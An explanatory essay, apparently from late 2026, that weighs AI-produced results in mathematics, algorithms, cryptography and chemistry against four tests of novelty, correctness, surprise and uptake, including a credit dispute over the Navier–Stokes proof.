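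Those agents could build on a published method. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built singular flows by stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force could be badly behaved, which the Clay Institute's statement does not allow. Quanta Magazine describes fixing this as the remaining hurdle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the institute's description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

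OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (word fragments) the agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the roughly 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million, some 4,000 times the $1,550 or so for the 31 million tokens behind Claude's zeta result. These estimates are rough because they exclude the text that the models read and neither company pays public prices.

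### The dispute over credit

OpenAI began its effort after a rumour about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had spent about a year working on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Scientific American, progress was slow until August 15, when they proved that the Euler equations break down under a smooth force. A week later they had a proof verified in Lean. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". They wanted to write the proof up properly, but released three rough papers late on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

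Buckmaster published an angry statement with them. The newsletter Understanding AI summarises his account. On September 3 he contacted a mathematician at OpenAI to let the company know that the rumours were probably about his project with Alpöge, who was working on it in his spare time. Three days later Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, offered to let Buckmaster write the paper on the full Navier–Stokes result if he acknowledged that an OpenAI model had solved it. Alpöge would not be an author because he worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

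Buckmaster also appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from work he and Alpöge had done with the company's models. OpenAI denies that anyone there, human or AI, saw the work before its release. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out. It recognises that their work on the Euler equations with a force came first, and does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

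The published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are enough to explain why both teams took the same route. The two Euler results also differ, since OpenAI's uses no force. Both facts make a leak less likely, but the outside evidence doesn't settle whether one happened. The dispute affects the autonomy grade, because the result would no longer count as AI alone if the agents had used the pair's unpublished ideas.

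Mathematicians also complained about racing to finish first after hearing of a colleague's promising early results, which they consider bad form. Understanding AI argues that if everyone did this, people would have to keep their work secret until publication. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. If researchers decide they can't, outsiders will hear less about work in progress, and forecasting will become harder.

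Buckmaster and Alpöge continued their work, and on November 20 they announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that was stronger than OpenAI's. It received little attention because Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

### Hundreds of results at once

According to Understanding AI, OpenAI published 706 significant results together in early October, a release mathematicians now call "The Drop". The number of problems solved is probably much smaller, since TechRadar later counted 722 manuscripts covering only 400 problems. As with the Erdős problems, calculating a success rate would also require a count of the failures.

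At least one result in the release mattered quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline of his own proof begins with an argument OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends less than six weeks later, on November 16.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation cannot have too many solutions, Stepanov built a function that is zero many times over at each solution. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, so if each solution uses up several of them, there can't be many solutions. But checking for repeated zeros requires derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole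 number.

Alpöge is fairly specific about who led when. He combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. A chain of transformations called theta lifts took the place of repeated zeros, with each lift replacing one repetition. Claude proposed a chain of about √X steps for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand steps for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". From about that point, he writes, Claude far outpaced him. He is not an expert in the mathematics used in the later steps, and he warns that his description of them, which paraphrases a machine-written summary, might make no sense.

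No outsider watched the work, so Alpöge is the only source for how much of it he did and how much Claude did. He has a reason to praise Claude, because he works for the company that makes it, but he also has a personal reason to claim as much of the proof as he can. Other mathematicians call the result "centaur science", work that neither person nor machine could have done alone, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

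Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, because the machine-written English draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean communities checked it unusually thoroughly. They read the statement to confirm that it is the Riemann hypothesis, and stripped the files down to bare data in case the original code contained something malicious. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities then ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

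Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions, depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, there was a version with about 76,000 lines, according to Datta (2026) in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. That is less than half a percent of the original length.

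Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that aims to prove an even more general statement. Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) describes it as "all human, with no AI". Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years and planned to spend another year polishing it at Stanford. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been checking it for months and thought it was going well. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros.

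Whether the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as novel depends partly on Masullo's draft. If mathematicians can repair the draft, people were perhaps a year or two from a proof without AI, and the AI-assisted proof would fail a test that requires that people were unlikely to find the result within ten years. If they can't, the AI-assisted proof may have come decades early. Almost nobody knew about the draft before November 20, so specialists' estimates of what people could do without AI would have left it out.

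### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

The latest result concerns the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Topologists treat two shapes as the same if one can be matched to the other continuously, without tearing. A stricter standard requires the matching to be smooth as well, with no creases or corners. The conjecture was that any four-dimensional shape that matches the sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. In six papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one only continuously. Lean has confirmed the main result, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The Poincaré conjecture on the Clay Institute's list, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003, is a different question about three dimensions.

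### Proofs that people do not yet understand

Judged by the four tests, the main results look like this in early December:

| Result | New | Correct | Unexpected to experts | Taken up by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 (January) | Yes, in a tightened version | Lean | Only that AI did it | Hardly |
| Unit distance (May) | Yes | Outside experts | Yes, most believed the opposite | Yes, Sawin improved it |
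| Bound on zeta zeros (August) | Yes | Experts and Lean | Yes, for the size of the jump | Yes, Lamzouri built on it |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Yes, on a published strategy | Lean | More the solver than the answer | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Yes | Lean | The date, not the answer | Just beginning |
| Smooth Poincaré (December) | Yes | Lean | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

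Only the unit distance result and the bound on the zeta zeros clearly pass all four. The two Millennium problems are far more famous, but uptake requires somebody to understand at least part of a proof, and that understanding has come slowly.

Some mathematicians think a proof that nobody understands is not yet a contribution. They value famous problems largely for what people learn by solving them. Tao said in March that they prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure it needs a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody learns what that connection is from a computer's confirmation that 17 million lines are correct. Live Science made the same objection to the Navier–Stokes proof, which mathematicians were still trying to understand almost a month after its release. The paper is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved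 one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

Bad writing adds to the problem. In August Alpöge and Claude settled the old question of whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which would let geometers do calculus with complex numbers on it. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that the paper was poorly written. Buckmaster apologised for one of his September papers, calling it "AI slop".

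One reply is that understanding can come later. Lamzouri compares the AI to big machines that pull a treasure out of an archaeological site, while people dig slowly to learn how it got there. His own work shows that people can still work out the explanation afterwards. Mathematicians also simplified the unit distance proof to a few pages, and Bloom concluded that they had learned something from it, because number theory proved more relevant to such questions than anyone had suspected. But he noted that it brought no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

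For the Riemann hypothesis, this reply is still a prediction. Alpöge expects massive simplifications, and the shortened Lean version is an encouraging start, but fewer lines of code don't necessarily make an argument easier to follow. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI models, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but does not yet prove any of them outright.

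The other reply is that a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Those that need only the version for Dirichlet L-functions now hold without that assumption. Critics can answer that mathematicians had taken the hypothesis for granted for decades, so they have gained certainty but no method. The argument from usefulness is weaker for Navier–Stokes. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that a solution would not radically change how people model weather or climate, because engineers and forecasters already know well what their simulations can and cannot do.

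These replies affect how a forecast resolves. A judge who counts use of the *theorem* as uptake could pass the Riemann result immediately, because hundreds of papers already explore its consequences. But if the judge wants experts to use the *ideas in the proof*, the result would have to wait until someone can explain those ideas.

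## The record in code and algorithms

A breakthrough in code can mean that AI writes ordinary software much faster than people do, or that it finds a new algorithm (a step-by-step method for solving a problem). Brockman's forecast that models would solve hard problems in coding fits either meaning. AI has done both, but only new algorithms can pass the four tests.

### Faster programming

In May 2026, Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #169* noted a nine-day rewrite of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, into more than a million lines of Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, is the Anthropic employee who later asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. By November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, Cisco planned to have two people rewrite 98 percent of its old code within two years. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cites a *TIME* report that Claude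 was writing 70 to 90 percent of the code Anthropic used to develop future models.

These figures mostly measure volume, Cisco's is only a plan, and none has a comparison group that worked without AI. Even if the gains are as large as they look, such work isn't a move 37. A perfect rewrite of Bun behaves exactly like the old version, so its programmers try to avoid new behavior.

### AlphaEvolve

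AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for new algorithms by imitating natural selection. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any proposed solution. The system then repeats a loop, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes:

1. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs it has so far.
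2. A language model proposes changes to them.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each changed program.
4. The best ones join the collection, and the loop starts again.

AlphaEvolve's collection could fill up with near-copies of one good program. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve also keeps programs that differ in length or complexity, or lets separate groups evolve on "islands" (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

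The evaluator plays the role that a game's final result played for AlphaGo. But someone has to write the evaluator, which can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Results that need this much human guidance are AI-assisted.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a new way to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), which computers do constantly in graphics, scientific computing and AI. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices the standard way takes 8 multiplications of numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, the first improvement in 56 years, not counting methods that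 work only in special kinds of arithmetic or don't extend to larger matrices.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix, because a program can apply the method again to smaller blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows, it can do this six times, which takes about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method ((48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88). But additions also take time, so the total number of operations matters. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a total of about 7.4 × n^2.792 for a 48-multiplication method and about 6 × n^2.807 for a standard version of Strassen's. By that count, the newer method needs fewer operations only for matrices with about a million rows or more.

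AlphaEvolve's method is new, anyone can check it by algebra, and it improved on a number that specialists had been unable to improve since 1969. They have since built on the method, for example by finding versions that avoid the complex numbers AlphaEvolve used. The method passes all four tests, but it is a small advance. AlphaEvolve also no longer stands out, because *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats its reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

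### Matrix multiplication since then

Theorists care more about very large matrices than about 4-by-4 ones. They measure progress by the exponent ω, the smallest power for which multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps as n grows. The school method gives 3, Strassen's gives 2.81 and AlphaEvolve's gives 2.79. Researchers had reached 2.376 by 1990, but lowered it only to just under 2.372 over the next 35 years. In autumn 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

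Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a simpler version of the proof. It starts from polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with a terms each takes only 2a − 1 multiplications, because it is enough to evaluate both at 2a − 1 points, multiply the values and work out the product from them. Doğan and colleagues then measure how much matrix multiplication one can extract from many such polynomial multiplications. On a suitable scale, the amount is at least a^(4/3) and the cost is (2a − 1)^(3/ω). Nobody can extract more than they pay for, so

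a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω)

As a grows, this can stay true only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means that ω ≤ 9/4.

The crucial step is a rule for adding up the values of several pieces that share one of their inputs. Combined with an object that Strassen published in 1987, this rule is enough to give ω < 2.3212, which beats every bound people had obtained with the standard approach since 1990. So specialists had most of the ingredients for decades. By November 9, Doğan and colleagues had listed seven other works that simplified or extended OpenAI's proof and had formalised their own version in Lean. The result passes all four tests, and other researchers took it up unusually quickly.

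On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can do better. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the paper also contained a result the company had not announced. It is a lower bound on how many simple logic gates, like those in computer chips, a circuit needs to check whether all the items in a list are different. For problems of this kind, people had only proved that the number of gates must grow in proportion to the length of the list, n. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the new bound is n(log n)^a for some a above zero, which grows faster.

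Williams said this kind of problem has essentially been a black hole for research since the early 1970s. Zamir thinks the by-product may matter more than anything OpenAI's models had solved before. It bears on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Zamir said that if the chance of someone settling that question was 1 percent yesterday, it is perhaps 5 percent now. Lean has checked part of the matrix result but not this bound, so for now confidence in the bound depends on specialists' reading of a long and difficult text.

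### Problems that people thought were hard

OpenAI's release of October 6 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that fast algorithms can't even find good approximate answers to many optimisation problems unless P equals NP. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, first compared the paper to something written by a person on psychedelics. After weeks of study with colleagues she could explain its main innovation, and Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, announces her lecture on it. (The two are married.)

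Aaronson also reports how many attempts failed, which OpenAI's release did not. The company apparently tried its model on about 4,000 problems and solved roughly 10 percent, using about three hours of computing on each solved problem. That success rate is five times the rate on Erdős problems early in the year, although the two sets of problems differ. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results.

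The day before that release, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams posted a paper about two textbook problems. The first, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The second asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. The usual methods take about n² steps for the first and n³ for the second. Decades of work had sped up both, but never by a fixed power of n, however small. Many specialists assumed that such a speedup was impossible, and used that assumption to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too.

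*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows that 3SUM does not require about n^2 steps, nor shortest paths about n^3, as had been assumed. Claude discovered an algorithm that leads to about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. It computes selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices, using a method from 1982 but skipping the operations needed only for the other entries. Researchers had already proved that a fast algorithm for this task would yield fast ones for 3SUM and shortest paths, and had treated this as evidence that the task was hard. Those same proofs show how to use Claude's algorithm to solve both problems faster.

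The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so 3SUM would take less than 2 percent fewer steps even if the new method had no extra overhead. Even so, the discovery is one of the clearest move 37 breakthroughs so far. Most experts believed the opposite, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other formulas and failed. Claude verified the main results in Lean. Aaronson notes that Anthropic offered Alman and Vassilevska Williams compensation for writing up the result, so their paper is weak evidence that other researchers are using it. Other work that soon followed, including *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (2026), is better evidence.

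### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose a company wants to connect some towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is a minimum spanning tree. Otakar Borůvka published the first algorithm for finding one in 1926. One simple method is to sort the links by cost and add them one by one, cheapest first, skipping any that would close a loop. But the number of steps needed to sort m links by comparing their costs grows faster than m. Theorists wanted a linear-time algorithm, whose number of steps grows in proportion to m.

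Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe how close researchers came to a linear-time algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the lowest-weight set of links connecting a network, without using randomness. In 1995, Karger, Klein and Tarjan reached linear time on average with an algorithm that picks a random half of the links, finds the lowest-weight tree among them and uses it to rule out links that are too heavy. A fixed rule for choosing the half wouldn't work because, as notes from the University of Alberta explain, someone could arrange the weights so that all the bad links survive. In 2000, Chazelle published an algorithm that doesn't use randomness but takes m × α steps, where m is the number of links and α is a function that grows extremely slowly. Two years later, Pettie and Ramachandran found an algorithm that is provably as fast as possible, up to a constant factor,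 but they couldn't determine how fast that is.

On November 23, 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) settled whether minimum spanning trees can be found in linear time without randomness, 31 years after the randomised algorithm. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the ideas themselves. Their account is stronger evidence for AI working alone than a company's account of its own model, because researchers normally gain by claiming more of the credit.

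The algorithm is new, and three people who understand it have checked it. It was probably not a great surprise, since a randomised version existed and nobody had shown that a deterministic one was impossible. It was published less than two weeks ago, so it is too early to judge uptake. Few programmers will need it, because α is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist, as Cristian points out in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*

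### Cryptography

AI's findings in cryptography have already changed people's plans. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to verify who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. An international team designed it to withstand future quantum computers, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

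In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical. The project took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The person running it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised the model on matters such as keeping track of ideas.

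HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the result was announced, PostQuantum.com reported in September. The result was only a limited surprise, because cryptography competitions exist to find flaws, and researchers had broken an earlier candidate in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic itself describes the result as expected.

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Earlier that week, the US National Security Agency had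 spoken of a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

Outsiders can't apply the four tests to a secret discovery. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed the discovery as new and valid, so outsiders have only official word for both. A forecast that requires a published result would resolve as no, even though governments are already acting on the discovery. There was an early hint in October, when Aaronson noticed that cryptography was conspicuously absent from OpenAI's release and added that the companies had quietly begun to test their models on it.

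### What an automatic test can settle

Comparing two attacks from Anthropic's July work shows how useful a quick test is. Besides the HAWK attack, Claude made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The AES attack is still far too slow to run, so people had to check the reasoning. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because a computer can run it from start to finish. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) also judged the two results very different in quality.

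An automated test speeds up the search as well as the checking, because the model can discard a bad idea and try another without waiting for an expert. This is how AlphaEvolve tries so many programs.

A computer can check in linear time whether a given tree is a network's minimum spanning tree, but no number of trials can show that an algorithm takes linear time on *every* network. That requires a proof, and so does any claim that no fast algorithm exists. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released separate proofs of one such claim, Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture is that calculating a quantity called the permanent takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of the input size. Aaronson explains that theorists had seen it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP.

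People can test a new algorithm by running it, so a forecast about one may resolve within days of an announcement. For a claim about the limits of all algorithms, the nearest thing to an automatic test is a proof in Lean. A forecast about such a claim may have to wait until someone translates the proof into Lean or specialists work through it.

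## The record in laboratory science and physics

A computer can check a mathematical proof, but someone has to run an experiment to confirm that a chemical reaction works or that an enzyme does what a model predicts. Experiments take materials and time, and when one fails, people still have to work out whether the idea or the procedure was wrong. This is probably one reason AI's confirmed results in chemistry and biology are mostly smaller than its results in mathematics. The largest in chemistry and biology is still AlphaFold, which passed its decisive test in 2020.

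### AlphaFold

DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicts a protein's shape, which largely determines what the protein does, from the order of the amino acids in its chain. AlphaFold 2 starts by collecting the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one needs a matching change in the other. A neural network uses these hints to estimate how every pair of positions is arranged, refines the estimates repeatedly and turns them into coordinates for the atoms.

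AlphaFold 2 was tested in CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Laboratories had already worked out the shapes but not published them, so the program could not have learned them in training. The test was also quick, because experimenters had done the slow work for their own reasons. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to an experiment.

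AlphaFold passes all four tests for a move 37 breakthrough. Its accuracy surprised specialists, DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists now use them routinely. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But people chose the problem and spent years designing a program for that one task, so AlphaFold is weak evidence about whether a general-purpose model can find something important by itself. Anthropic's Jonah Cool made a similar distinction in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). Cool wants agents to take over slow analysis and coordination in daily laboratory work, which might leave the critical discoveries to people.

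### Laboratories that optimise a score

Robots can make experiments more like games of Go by running many of them and scoring each one. RoboChem, which chemists at the University of Amsterdam presented in 2024, mixes about half a millilitre of ingredients, shines light on them to start a reaction and identifies the products with a spectrometer. A learning algorithm then chooses the next conditions to try. Eurasia Review's *Autonomous Synthesis Robot Uses AI To Speed Up Chemical Discovery* reports that RoboChem can optimise the production of ten to twenty molecules in a week, which would take a doctoral student several months. When the chemists had it repeat work from four published papers, it got better yields in about 80 percent of cases and similar ones in the rest.

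Timothy Noël, who leads the group, had worked on such reactions for more than a decade, but RoboChem found some that he could not have predicted, including reactions that need very little light. He understood their logic only in retrospect. His response was similar to that of Go players to move 37, though on a much smaller scale. The conditions were also similar, because attempts had a clear score and took little effort.

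A clear score can also hide a discovery. *What would it take for AI to discover penicillin* describes a hypothetical automated laboratory that redesigns the DNA of bacteria to make them produce more of a substance. One design happens to code for a powerful new antibiotic, which kills all the bacteria. The laboratory records a yield of 0 percent, and the algorithm learns to avoid similar designs. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because he paid attention to a spoiled experiment that had nothing to do with antibiotics.

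Sometimes the measurement itself is wrong. In November 2023, scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. The robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues examined each product and concluded that none was a new material.

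Schoop and Palgrave's group objected mainly that the A-Lab's targets came from calculations that ignore disorder. The calculations give each element its own fixed places in a crystal. In real samples, two elements can share the same places at random, and the result is often a material chemists already know. The group thought this explained about two-thirds of the claimed successes. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. That is a reasonable defence of the robots, but it doesn't support the claim of 41 discoveries.

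TechCrunch's *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy* still cites the 41 novel compounds, despite the objection, as background to Periodic Labs, a start-up that plans to combine simulations, robots and language models to discover materials. A forecast that a robotic laboratory would make 40 new compounds by the end of 2023 could have resolved as yes when the *Nature* paper appeared, and as no a few months later. Resolution criteria for this kind of result should require an outside group to examine the samples or the data first.

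### A new reaction in 31 days

Molecule.one, whose Maria system combines chemistry models with an automated laboratory, has run two well-documented projects with general-purpose models. The laboratory operates at an unusual scale, running 12,000 tiny reactions a week by October 2025, according to the company's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025).

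The first project, with OpenAI, improved a known reaction. OpenAI reports in *AI chemist improves reaction* that it gave GPT-5.4 the open-ended goal of improving one of several important classes of reaction. The model chose a difficult version of Chan-Lam coupling, which uses copper to attach ring-shaped groups to a nitrogen atom in drug-like molecules. It suggested that mild oxidants similar to the compound TEMPO would raise the yield and reduce by-products.

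Maria ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* reports that the mean yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 percent, and the share of reactions that yielded more than 30 percent rose from 15.6 to 37.5 percent. Chemists then repeated 14 representative reactions by hand. Eleven gave higher yields, and in eight of those the yield more than doubled. Four outside chemists agreed that the work was new enough to publish. But Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, calls the use of TEMPO in this reaction "underexplored", which suggests that it was a sensible idea few people had tried, rather than one experts expected to fail.

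The second project, with Google, was more ambitious because it aimed at a new reaction. Work began on October 2, 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon model in place of GPT-5.4. The goal was to join two common molecular building blocks with a carbon-carbon bond, which is useful for making drugs, and to do it all in one container. Chemists call this a one-pot process, and it saves the cost of isolating the intermediate products.

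The idea was to remove one nitrogen atom from a molecule so that the carbon atoms on either side could bond. Chemists already knew how to remove nitrogen in this way from some molecules, so the new part is probably the one-pot process and the range of ingredients it works with. Gemini and Maria produced the idea within three days. On October 12 they drew up a plan for 384 experiments, each with two starting compounds, and RBC-Ukraine reports that this took 30 minutes. Chemists checked and adjusted the plan before the robots carried it out.

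The first round failed. The intermediate products formed, but the nitrogen didn't come out as expected. The chemists later found that two ingredients present in nearly all 384 experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had identified while planning. One experiment that happened to leave out the problematic ingredient worked.

The chemists, Gemini and Maria then planned another series, replacing that ingredient and changing other conditions. This time 37 of 96 attempts (39 percent) succeeded. In a final cycle, six of seven one-pot reactions gave the desired product, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*. By November 1 the team had shown that the reaction works with a broad range of starting compounds.

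UA.News credits the AI with the idea of removing a nitrogen atom, but RBC-Ukraine says the researchers set that task, so the reports differ on how autonomous the AI was. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* says that Gemini and Maria "conceived and validated" the process, and calls the work "near-autonomous". Even by the company's account, chemists diagnosed why the first round failed, and the project might well have ended there without them, so the result is AI-assisted. The models' interpretations of scientific papers also included invented facts, and the researchers think it is too early to give the models full control of experiments.

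A faster model would have saved little time. If Gemini had produced the plan for the first round in three minutes instead of 30, the project would have finished 27 minutes earlier. The three rounds add up to 487 reactions, which the laboratory could run in about seven hours at its 2025 pace. Most of the month went on other work, such as checking the plan, preparing ingredients, analysing products and finding out what had gone wrong.

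Running many projects at once is a more promising way to speed up research. The researcher Stan Jastrzębski suggests that thousands of autonomous cycles might lead to "alien science", with methods and discoveries that don't follow the path people would have taken. That is speculation for now, and such cycles would require models that can recover from a failed round without help. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, tested something like this skill with an AI scientist called Albert. Albert had to use trial and error to work out the rules of worlds invented so that remembering real chemistry would not help. In one world, it mixed 40 base compounds to make the best possible alloy, with a penalty for each experiment, and had to decide when to stop. ARIA found that the abilities of leading models had improved sharply, but unevenly across domains.

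### Discoveries that somebody had already made

In two cases in biology, AI reached a finding that a laboratory already had but had not published. The first came from AI Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several agents propose hypotheses, criticise one another's and rank the results. Google announced it in February 2025, and Google DeepMind (2026) opened it to individual researchers this May.

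José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside a shell, and wanted to know how nearly identical pieces had reached very different species. Years of experiments had shown that the shells pick up tails from various bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and that the tail determines which species they can enter. The team gave Google's Co-Scientist the question without the answer. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no.

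This is the best-confirmed of Co-Scientist's findings, because the experiments were done before the system produced its hypothesis, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit. It is weaker evidence of originality, because a 2023 paper from the same group had already reported that the shells take tails from phages. Penadés later acknowledged that the pieces of the answer had already been published, though nobody had put them together. The finding is therefore close to the lowest rung of Hassabis's ladder. Laboratory tests in cells, not patients, also supported some of the system's suggestions for treating leukaemia and liver scarring.

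The second case is more contentious. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a possible relative of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. The company's new biology group had asked Claude to search 1.9 billion protein clusters for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

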